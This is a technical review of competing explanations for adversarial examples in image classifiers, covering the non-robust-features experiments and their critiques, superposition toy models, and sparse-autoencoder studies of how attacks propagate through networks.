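To a person, every label in the shifted training set looks wrong. Its thousands of cats are all labelled "deer", and the images labelled "cat" are all birds. Someone who learned the labels from this set would call every new cat a deer and score 0% on the true labels, while random guessing would score 10%. The network trained on it scored 43.7%, although only a perturbation too small to notice connected each training image with the true meaning of its label.

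A case with two features shows how this can happen. Let R be a robust feature with value +1 or −1 and N a non-robust feature with value +0.1 or −0.1, both with the same sign as the true label. The attack can reverse N but not R, so in the shifted set N has the same sign as the new label and R has the opposite sign. Two rules fit these images perfectly, "predict the sign of N" and "predict the opposite sign to R". On clean photographs, where N and R have the same sign, a network that learned the first rule classifies every image correctly, and one that learned the second classifies every image incorrectly. If N were an accident of the first network, unrelated to the classes, predicting from it would be no better than guessing.

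Real networks learn some of each rule. The network trained on the shifted CIFAR-10 set gave clean images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the trained network gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, as we would expect if small perturbations of a robust network contain few predictive patterns. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test images, where accuracy was 44% for the shifted version and 55% for the random one. The networks' accuracy therefore did not come only from choices tuned to the old test images.

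The shifted version also answers Goh's concern about mixed features. If the attack had reversed only the useless part of a mixture, the useful part would have been paired with the wrong label, and the new network would have learned to misclassify clean images.

### Traces of visible features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first and wrote their own code for the experiment with wrong labels. Both reproduced the effect, and none of the commentators had a failed replication. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer added a related case in which networks learned to classify images from only their high-frequency part, the fine detail that looks meaningless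 to people.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the random version excludes features that people can see. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels are uncorrelated with the feature at first, but the attack raises it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which creates a weak correlation in the correct direction. A new network could then learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this correlation.

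To measure this, Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and trained a linear model on them alone. Trained on the random set, the model reached 23.5% on clean test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The total to compare this with is 63.3%, the figure for CIFAR-10, but Goh uses 88%, which is the figure for the ImageNet groups. Since he used only linear features, the true contribution of visible features could be larger. Trained on the shifted set, the model reached only 6.81%, less than guessing, because visible features there point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted version, and the authors replied that they had designed that version for this reason. The 43.7% from the shifted set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random set.

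### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result depends on how the attacker searches. A gradient step that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and a new network can learn from the blue. To prevent this, he trained ten further networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same task and looked for perturbations that fool the network f while the other ten keep the true label. Each step moves the image in the direction

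−(∇ₓJ(f, x, target class) + average over i of ∇ₓJ(fᵢ, x, true class))

The attack still fooled f on about 99% of images, but the examples almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using both a standard gradient attack and his own. His L2 limit was 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Attack that produced the training images | Clean images given the true label | Clean images given the shifted label |
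|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 limit 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, L2 limit 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, L∞ limit 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ten-network attack, L2 limit 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, ten-network attack, L∞ limit 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which included cat images labeled "deer", learned to classify cats as deer, as a person would if taught from the same images. They learned nothing true about the target class from the perturbations. Some adversarial examples are therefore what Nakkiran calls "bugs", quirks of one network with no basis in the data.

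However, the construction may add useful patterns as well as leave them out. The second term of the step strengthens whatever the ten other networks use as evidence for the true class, so the perturbation may contain predictive patterns for "cat" that help to hide the push towards "deer". Even so, f classifies the image as "deer" while ten networks trained on the same data do not, so whatever changes f's answer must be largely specific to f. Leftover starting weights could cause this, as could overlap between features inside the network.

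Nakkiran also built a task in which, he argues, the data contain no non-robust features. Every image is either all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier withstands perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 is trained on 10,000 such images until it fits 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changes its answer on almost every test image. The same network is robust if training stops after one pass through the data. In this task, the fragility comes from training the network until it memorises the wrong labels.

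He declined to use the formal definition for this argument because he considers it empty. For any robust feature, another function agrees with it on all natural images but varies wildly a short distance away from them. That function is useful and non-robust by the definition, so every data set has non-robust features.

In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the examples but denied having claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The original paper does say in a footnote that its findings do not exclude other causes. They had argued that repairing the bugs would not be enough as long as networks also use predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse. They added that on the shifted set, the patterns in the perturbation had a stronger influence than the visible ones, 43.7% against 16.2%. In Nakkiran's own replication, however, the standard attack under the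 L∞ limit gave the opposite order, with visible patterns ahead by 40.4% to 23.7%. Both replications found useful patterns in the perturbations, but those patterns had a stronger influence than the visible ones in only one of them.

Nakkiran pointed out that an attacker could exploit this by perturbing every training image towards the next class and leaving the correct labels in place. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on these images should assign clean test images to the previous class 43.7% of the time, for example by mistaking cats for birds. Nobody inspecting the training set would see anything wrong. He derived this prediction from the published figures and did not test it in a separate experiment.

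### Copying the first network through its mistakes

Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations are not essential. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

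In a stranger variant, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label the Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. It might label a dress as an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing images with these digit labels then classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy. Wallace regards all these cases as model distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. On this view, the wrong labels work because they carry information about the trained network that produced them.

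Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiments worked across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It can only copy features, and those must be useful if the copy does well on new images. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a "frog" because frog pictures are often green. A new network trained on that mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which is a real, if crude, regularity in the data. They also noted that distillation alone does not explain why Nakkiran's examples fail. The labels on those examples agree with the first network's answers just as well, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing about the target classes.

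The two kinds of wrong label also carry different information. In Wallace's data, the photographs are unmodified, and each wrong label reflects which class the network treated as similar. In the shifted set, the true class alone determines the label, which therefore contains no information about the network, so whatever the new network learns about the correct meaning of "deer" must come from the perturbation. Wallace's experiments show that learning from wrong labels is a general effect, but they do not identify another source for the information in the shifted set.

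One of his illustrations limits the conclusion. He gave random labels to 32 random points in the plane and trained a small network to reproduce the labels. A new network trained only on the first one's adversarial examples got 23 of the original 32 labels right. Random labels have no predictive features, so a perturbation can convey what a network memorised, not only what it learned about the classes. Accuracy on new test images distinguishes the two, and the CIFAR-10 experiments measured it.

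### Do the features survive another way of training?

A pattern can be useful to a classifier without meaning anything. If someone stamps the same small mark on every training picture of a cat, the mark predicts "cat" very well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspected that non-robust features are shortcuts of this kind. They proposed a stricter test of usefulness, which is that a feature should help under several different ways of training a network, including some that never use labels.

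The researchers built robust and non-robust data sets by the filtering method, limiting the pixel changes for the non-robust set to an L2 distance of 0.5. They trained networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised, using tasks built from unlabelled images. These tasks were recognising two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and tested it on natural images. Each score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original images, and the lowest of the four scores is used for each data set.

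On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307, where guessing would score at least 0.1. With ordinary training alone, the two scores were nearly equal in the figures from Ilyas and colleagues, at 0.854 and 0.823. The pattern was similar when the non-robust features came from a self-supervised network. On a set built with the picture-matching method, a new network reached 60.0% accuracy when trained by the same method, 18.7% when trained with labels, and about 10% when trained to fill in patches. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same.

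The low scores in Li and colleagues' experiment show that these methods don't pick up non-robust features, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that the features are not real. In the non-robust set, the visible content of each picture comes from a random image and has no relation to the label. Training a network to fill in missing patches strongly favours representing that visible content over a faint pattern that contributes almost nothing to the pixels. The network would miss the pattern even if it predicted the label perfectly, so the features could still be useful in the sense of the original definition. Whether a pattern that only some learners can use is a real property of the world or an artefact is a philosophical question, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses it.

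The other half of their study concerns the robust data set. Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, a network trained on it kept 14.35% accuracy against the standard gradient attack and 12.37% against AutoAttack. The stronger attack lowered accuracy by only two points, but the network had little robustness even against the standard one. The figures also depend on details of training. Under an L2 attack, robust accuracy was 19.49% when the training images included random flips and crops and 8.24% when they did not. Self-supervised networks trained on robust data sets had almost no robustness, 0.23% in the worst case.

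These results weaken the claim that robustness can come from the data alone. Filtering the training set helps, since an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of about zero under the same attacks, but it provides far less robustness than adversarial training.

### Why a perturbation can contain the training data

A simplified calculation shows how a perturbation that looks like noise can hold information about the classes. Take a linear classifier with two classes whose weights are the sum of the N training images, each multiplied by its label:

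w = y₁x₁ + … + y_N·x_N

The strongest L2 perturbation towards a target label t is ε·t·w/‖w‖. It has the direction of w, so every perturbation is a faint copy of the whole training set, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted. Now attack each image towards a random label tᵢ and train a second classifier of the same kind on the results. Since tᵢ·tᵢ = 1, its weights are

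w′ = (t₁x₁ + … + t_N·x_N) + N·ε·w/‖w‖

The terms in the bracket have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the length of their sum grows only like √N. The last term grows like N and points in the same direction as the original weights. With enough images, the second classifier therefore becomes nearly the same as the first, even though it was trained on random labels.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved results of this kind for a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually perpendicular examples. Even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information for the new network to generalise, and under mild conditions its decision boundary matches that of a normally trained network except in certain regions. Their later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024),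 does not require perpendicular examples and assumes instead that the hidden layer is wide. The new network then makes the same predictions as a network trained on clean images with correct labels. The theorem applies to two-class problems with random wrong labels, where the network is trained by gradient flow and its last layer stays fixed.

The random labels matter, as the same calculation shows. If every label is reversed, the bracket no longer cancels and becomes −w. The second classifier is then

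w′ = (N·ε/‖w‖ − 1)·w

which has the correct direction only if ε exceeds ‖w‖/N. With equally large classes, that is half the distance between the two class averages, and a perturbation of that size would carry a typical image halfway to the other class. So for this simple classifier the shifted experiment fails at any limit that deserves to be called small. Real networks succeed at it, presumably because they can separate a faint pattern from the visible ones and give it a large weight of its own, as in the example with R and N. The calculation explains the easier experiment, and leaves the more convincing one without an equally simple explanation.

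### What the experiments establish

The shifted-label result has held up in independent code, on new test images and under Goh's check for visible features. At least some perturbations from standard attacks therefore carry information about the true classes. Using such information makes a network fragile, and optimising better for accuracy would not remove this cause of fragility. This may also explain why unrelated networks share adversarial examples, since networks trained on the same kind of photographs can find the same patterns.

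Not all adversarial examples work this way. Nakkiran's attack succeeds about as often as the standard one within the same limits, so each network also makes many errors near the original images that have nothing to do with useful patterns of the target class. None of these experiments measures how much each kind of error contributes to the error rate under an ordinary attack. The filtered training set comes closest. Removing what a robust network ignores from the training images raised robust accuracy at the 0.5 limit from zero to about 22%, compared with 71% for adversarial training. The gap could mean that the filter let non-robust features through, or that networks are also fragile for reasons that no change to the training images would fix.

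## Overlapping features inside the network

Nakkiran's attack showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Such quirks may come from the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer with m units outputs m numbers, which define a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. A "floppy ear" feature, for example, would be strong when the point lies far along the floppy-ear direction. At most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but many more than m features may be useful to the network.

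In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activity in one feature causes false readings on others, which is called interference. These false readings are mostly small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can look for an input that makes them add up.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

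h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. Before the ReLU, the network's reading of that feature is

‖W_i‖²·x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)·x_j + b_i

The first term is the feature itself, the second is interference from all the others, and the third is a learned constant.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. With W = [1, −1], an input that contains only the first feature makes h positive. The first output is then correct, and the ReLU sets the negative value for the second feature to zero, which is also correct. Errors occur only when both features are present and partly cancel.

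If the features are equally important and each is present with probability p, a network that stores both without a bias has an average total squared error of p²/3. A network that keeps one and always outputs the average value of the other has an average error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. For p = 0.1, the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031. Without the ReLU, the negative readings would also add error, and a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

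When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, at 90% sparsity, the features' directions formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions of length 1 in a pentagon have an overlap of 0.31. A negative bias can remove the interference this causes. With squared lengths of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature at full strength gives a reading of 1 and all the others read 0. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are at full strength, the absent feature reads 0.45. At 90% sparsity both neighbours are present only 1% of the time, so the error adds little to the network's average loss.

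### How an attacker uses the overlaps

Suppose that all directions have length 1, that 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.2, and that an attacker may change the feature values by a total L2 distance of ε. Spending the whole budget on the target raises its reading by ε. Spreading it equally over the 100 other features changes each of them by ε/10, and the target's reading rises by

100 × 0.2 × ε/10 = 2ε

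which is twice as much, although the target feature itself has not changed. The best mixture of the two attacks gives √5·ε, or about 2.24ε. Random changes to the 100 features typically move the target by only 0.2ε. This is the same arithmetic as in a linear classifier with many pixels, applied to features instead. Overlaps of 0.2 are more useful to the attacker than the target itself once there are more than 25 of them.

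Feature directions that are spread evenly give a similar result to the example. If n directions of length 1 are spread this way over m dimensions, the squares of one direction's overlaps with all n directions, including itself, add up to n/m. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, the best attack then moves the reading by ε·√(n/m), so the squared error that an attacker can cause on one feature is proportional to the number of features per dimension. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the reading again moves by about 2.24ε, and the typical overlap is 0.2. Some overlaps will be negative, and the attacker lowers those features instead of raising them.

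In this calculation the attacker changes feature values directly. Someone attacking a photograph can only change pixels, so the argument holds only if small pixel changes can slightly activate many features at once. If the overlapping features respond only to large, visible things such as an ear or a wheel, a faint perturbation will hardly activate them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the effect builds up with depth, because the false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again. Toy models with a single hidden layer cannot be used to test this.

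### Changing the amount of superposition

A feature that the network has fully learned has a direction of length about 1, and a feature it ignores has length 0. Adding up the squares of all the weights therefore gives roughly the number of features that the network represents, and the number per dimension is

‖W‖² / m

where m is the number of hidden units. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, which changes this number, and attacked each network with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient attacks had trouble with very sparse inputs, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and then provide no gradient. They instead computed the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and kept the most damaging one. As superposition increased, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as one without it, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features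 per dimension.

A larger training set would not remove this vulnerability. When features are sparse, storing them in superposition gives the lowest average error even with unlimited data, because the rare combinations of features that an attacker would choose hardly affect the average.

Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition could also explain other facts about adversarial examples. If a network must give up superposition to become robust, it can represent fewer features, so it should be less accurate and easier to interpret. But they hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, and pointed out that there are convincing explanations that don't involve it. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but they had to use perturbations 80% as long as the input to eliminate it completely.

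Gorton and Lewis think it possible that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks that stored 100 features in 20 hidden units, and varied the share of inputs in which each feature was present from 100% down to 10%. Their formula for features per dimension divides by n, which they also use for the number of features. Dividing by the 100 features would give about 1 at most and could hardly ever indicate superposition, so the divisor must be the 20 hidden units.

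Sparser features again led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. With the attack from the 2022 experiments, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this drop. One plausible reason is that raising one feature in an opposite pair can only lower the reading of the other, so an attacker can't make an absent feature appear present.

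Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which may account for some of the difference between the networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make sparse networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active and fewer gradients get through. Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and adding adversarial training. The networks became less vulnerable, and the number of features per dimension fell. In one pair they examined, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

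The robust networks were often less vulnerable than ordinary networks with the same number of features per dimension. Adversarial training must therefore do something besides reducing that number, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others. The experiment also shows only that training for robustness reduces superposition, not that this reduction made the networks robust.

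### A task with a correct label

The networks in these experiments reconstruct their inputs, so they have no labels to get wrong. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a classification task in which the correct label of any input, attacked or not, is easy to compute. Each of k classes has its own block of input values, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network passes the input through m hidden units and then computes one logit per class:

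h = W_e·x, z = W_d·h

Let w_s be the row of W_d for the source class and w_t the row for the target class. A perturbation δ changes the difference between their logits by (w_t − w_s)·W_e·δ. Under an L2 limit, the most effective perturbation is therefore proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, each class's input enters the hidden layer along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read out that class's logit. The attack therefore changes each class's input in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s.

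Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, −1)/√2. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 changes the inputs of the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. Class 3's input changes most, even though it has nothing to do with the choice between the other two. If w₃ is (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack doesn't change class 3's input at all. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, so the attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

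Many-step gradient attacks found perturbations that closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0. This match is weak evidence that superposition is the cause, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and the attack follows gradients. An independent replication found the same match in networks with a separate dimension for every class, even though the attacks there did not change the answer.

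The effect on robust accuracy is more informative. This table gives the percentage of inputs that the networks still classified correctly under attack in the original experiment and in the replication.

| Classes per hidden unit | 2 hidden units, original | 2 hidden units, replication | 5 hidden units, original | 5 hidden units, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
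| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Some of the numbers differ widely, perhaps because the replication trained its networks four times as long and used a stronger attack, but the trend is the same in every column.

Each row of the table also has more classes than the one above it, which gives the network more ways to be wrong. The number of classes alone cannot explain the difference in robust accuracy between eight classes in two hidden units and ten classes in five, which was 11.1% versus 87.2% in the original experiment and 18.7% versus 70.5% in the replication. In a separate test with one hidden unit per class, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts and found no perturbation that changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

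### Transfer between networks with similar arrangements

If the feature directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, all the overlaps are equal and so are the best attacks, so an attack on one network should transfer to the other. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that correlations in the data determine how similar the arrangements of features are. In each of three conditions, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and tested attacks between all 45 pairs.

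| Which inputs tend to be active together | Share of attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None, all are independent | 5% |
| Inputs of paired classes | 33% |
| Inputs of neighbouring classes on a circle | 98% |

When the inputs are independent, all arrangements that separate the classes work equally well, and each network ends up with its own. The circular pattern allows almost no variation in the arrangement, so the networks become nearly identical apart from a rotation. In the replication, transfer rose in the same order, although the rates differed.

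Stevinson and colleagues think that features which are often active together move to perpendicular directions because this prevents interference between them. In the replication, this happened only when the hidden layer had enough room. In a tighter layer, paired features collapsed onto a shared direction. Elhage and colleagues had also seen correlated features merge as the features became less sparse. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the explanation of transfer, which requires only that different networks arrive at similar arrangements.

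Like the cluster model of Frei and colleagues, this account relates transfer to the data, but it also allows some errors to be specific to one network. It would fit Nakkiran's attack if part of each network's arrangement of features is accidental, but nobody has measured the overlaps in the networks he used.

### Superposition at the last layer of image classifiers

In an image classifier, the last layer computes the logit of each class c as w_c·h, where h is the network's internal representation of the image. The vectors w_c are part of the network's weights, so their overlaps are easy to measure. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer of m units just before the last layer, which forces these vectors to overlap more as m gets smaller. They trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 and other datasets.

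For every successful attack, they compared two lists of numbers with one entry per class. The first list contained the overlaps w_c·(w_t − w_s), which depend only on the last layer's weights. The second contained the effect of the pixel perturbation on each logit, estimated from the gradients. They left out the source and target classes, whose entries would agree automatically. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 2/255.

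| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest network, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation fell in the same way as the layer got wider in ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, two networks with very different designs.

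Part of this agreement follows from the network's architecture. The logits are a linear function of the narrow layer, so any perturbation that moves h from the source class towards the target class must shift the other logits according to their overlaps. Because h has only two dimensions, it has few other ways to move. The correlation would therefore be high regardless of why the earlier layers are so sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

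The last column is a more direct test, and it counts against superposition at the last layer as the main cause. Widening the layer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap by a factor of five, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that the vulnerability is not simply a result of reduced capacity, because accuracy under attack was low at every width, whereas accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects fell along with clean accuracy in the narrow networks. That seems right, but by the same reasoning the vulnerability does not depend much on the overlap of the class directions either. Superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure, could still be responsible.

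Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights arranged the classes similarly, with "cat" close to "dog". The correlation between their overlaps was 0.80 to 0.99. Attacks should transfer between networks whose arrangements are this similar. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied from run to run. If the account is correct, attacks on the last layer should transfer less well between these fine-tuned networks, which would be fairly easy to test.

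Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. It can't be necessary, because linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, and they have no hidden layer to store features in.

### Sparse autoencoders as a measure of superposition

Nobody knows in advance which features the hidden layers of a real network contain, so their number and overlaps can't be measured directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the outputs of one layer from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which may be active at a time. If a layer stores many overlapping features, a few active directions should reconstruct its outputs badly, so a larger reconstruction error would indicate more superposition.

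They trained such autoencoders on four stages of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. One network had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions per input, and at each setting the more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors. Gorton and Lewis say the last stage has 2,048 dimensions. The last representation in a ResNet-18 has 512, but this mistake should not affect a comparison between networks of the same design.

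Reduced superposition is one possible reason for the autoencoders' lower error on robust networks. Another is that a robust network's outputs may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to compress. If all the outputs lay on a single line, an autoencoder would need only two directions to reconstruct them, however many features shared that line. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's outputs to the same mean and spread before training the autoencoders, but this does not remove correlations between units. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, and they argue that a successful prediction counts in favor of their hypothesis.

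Such compression can even occur alongside more interference. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation between class overlaps and attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An autoencoder would probably reconstruct the six-dimensional representation more accurately, so a researcher who relied on reconstruction error would conclude that superposition had decreased.

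A robust network may also have fewer features to store, because it has dropped the non-robust ones, which would make its outputs easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Superposition may really be lower in that case, but robustness would be the cause. Comparing the autoencoder with an ordinary linear compression of the same outputs would be a useful control. If the linear method improved just as much from ordinary to robust networks, the autoencoder's lower error would be weak evidence about overlapping features.

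Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot control the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changes, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. The narrow layer comes closest to such an intervention, but it was only at the end of the network, and accuracy under attack hardly changed.

### Following an error through the layers

Researchers can also take one adversarial image and look for where the processing within a network goes wrong. In 2017 Dong and colleagues used adversarial images to check what individual neurons detect. A neuron may appear to respond to one kind of object or part in natural photographs, but they found that adversarial images of unrelated content could activate the same neuron. They concluded that such neurons do not truly detect the objects that people associate with them. We would expect this under superposition,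 since a neuron that takes part in many overlapping features has no single meaning. We would also expect it if the neuron detects one simple pattern that people cannot see, so the finding does not show which explanation is correct.

The visual tools AEVis and Bluff compare how a normal and an attacked image pass through a network. AEVis selects the neurons and connections that matter most for each prediction and shows the layers in which the two paths separate. Bluff shows the pathways that an attack strengthens or weakens between the original class and the wrong one. Many of these differences in activity may have no effect on the answer. To show that one of them causes the error, a researcher has to reverse it inside the network and check whether the correct label returns.

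Springer and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the fragile patterns are often small parts of larger ones that people can see. A network that has learned both together, as what they call entangled features, responds to the small part alone, so an attacker only needs to change that part. In support, they found that perturbations made for robust networks transferred better than those made for ordinary ones. Entangled features occur together in photographs, unlike superposed features, which may be unrelated and share a direction only because the network lacks space.

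Sparse autoencoders let researchers trace an error in more detail, because they replace hundreds of hard-to-read neurons with a list of active features. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features in ResNet-18 for clean images, images attacked with one gradient step, and images attacked with many steps.

| Part of the network | Clean | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
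| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The many-step attack had its largest effect near the output, where attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to interference that accumulates from layer to layer. However, they trained the autoencoders on ordinary network activity. An attacked image produces unusual activity, and an autoencoder may need many directions to describe that activity even if the network has no overlapping features.

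*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested sparse autoencoders and a related tool on five families of language models by making small changes to the wording of a sentence and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the score to 0.27 in the worst layer, meaning that eight or nine of the 20 features were shared. Rephrasing the whole sentence lowered it to 0.05, or about two shared features. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with scores of 0.62 and 0.33. In one example, a synonym changed the leading features from those for cultivating a pathogen to those for workplace culture.

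Some of this instability comes from the underlying model rather than the autoencoders. The model changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes, so some of its internal features should change too. Ladner and Althoff also retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder to follow the model more closely on perturbed inputs. This reduced their upper bound on the error by about 90%, but still only two or three of the 20 leading features were guaranteed to stay active. They attribute the remaining instability mainly to the model.

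The same ambiguity affects any attempt to trace an adversarial image. An attack that changes the network's answer must also change its internal processing, so a new list of features may reflect either the network's error or a failure of the autoencoder. In an exploratory study of CLIP, Stevinson and colleagues used a partial check. They replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network on it. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the network still classified 99% of the clean images correctly, and the attack still succeeded on 98% to 99% of the attacked ones, so the reconstruction had evidently kept whatever caused the error. The check worked less well at layer 11, where 14% of the clean images lost their correct label and 11% of the attacked ones regained it. Passing this check shows that the cause of the error lies somewhere among the active features.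 To find out which ones are responsible, a researcher would still have to switch them off and see whether the answer changes.

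## Whether the explanations have been tested against one another

Researchers have tested most of these explanations one at a time and a few of them in pairs. Reviews from 2020, 2021 and 2025 describe the competing explanations without running experiments to compare them, and all three report that the field has not agreed on one. The most useful test available is transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also fools another, because the explanations differ on when this should happen.

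### How the reviews sort the hypotheses

Serban and colleagues list the hypotheses chronologically, with later evidence on each. The evidence counts against the pocket hypothesis, because Gu and Rigazio found that the pockets are fairly large and continuous, unlike scattered points. The hypothesis that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images led several groups to build detectors for them, but Carlini and Wagner got past the detectors with stronger attacks. Their success shows that the detectors were weak, but not whether the images that fooled them resemble natural ones.

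In their 2020 review, Serban and colleagues conclude that Tanay and Griffin's objections do not settle whether linearity explains adversarial examples, since near-linear behaviour may carry an image across a tilted boundary. They also knew of no study that connected non-robust features with the geometry of the data manifold.

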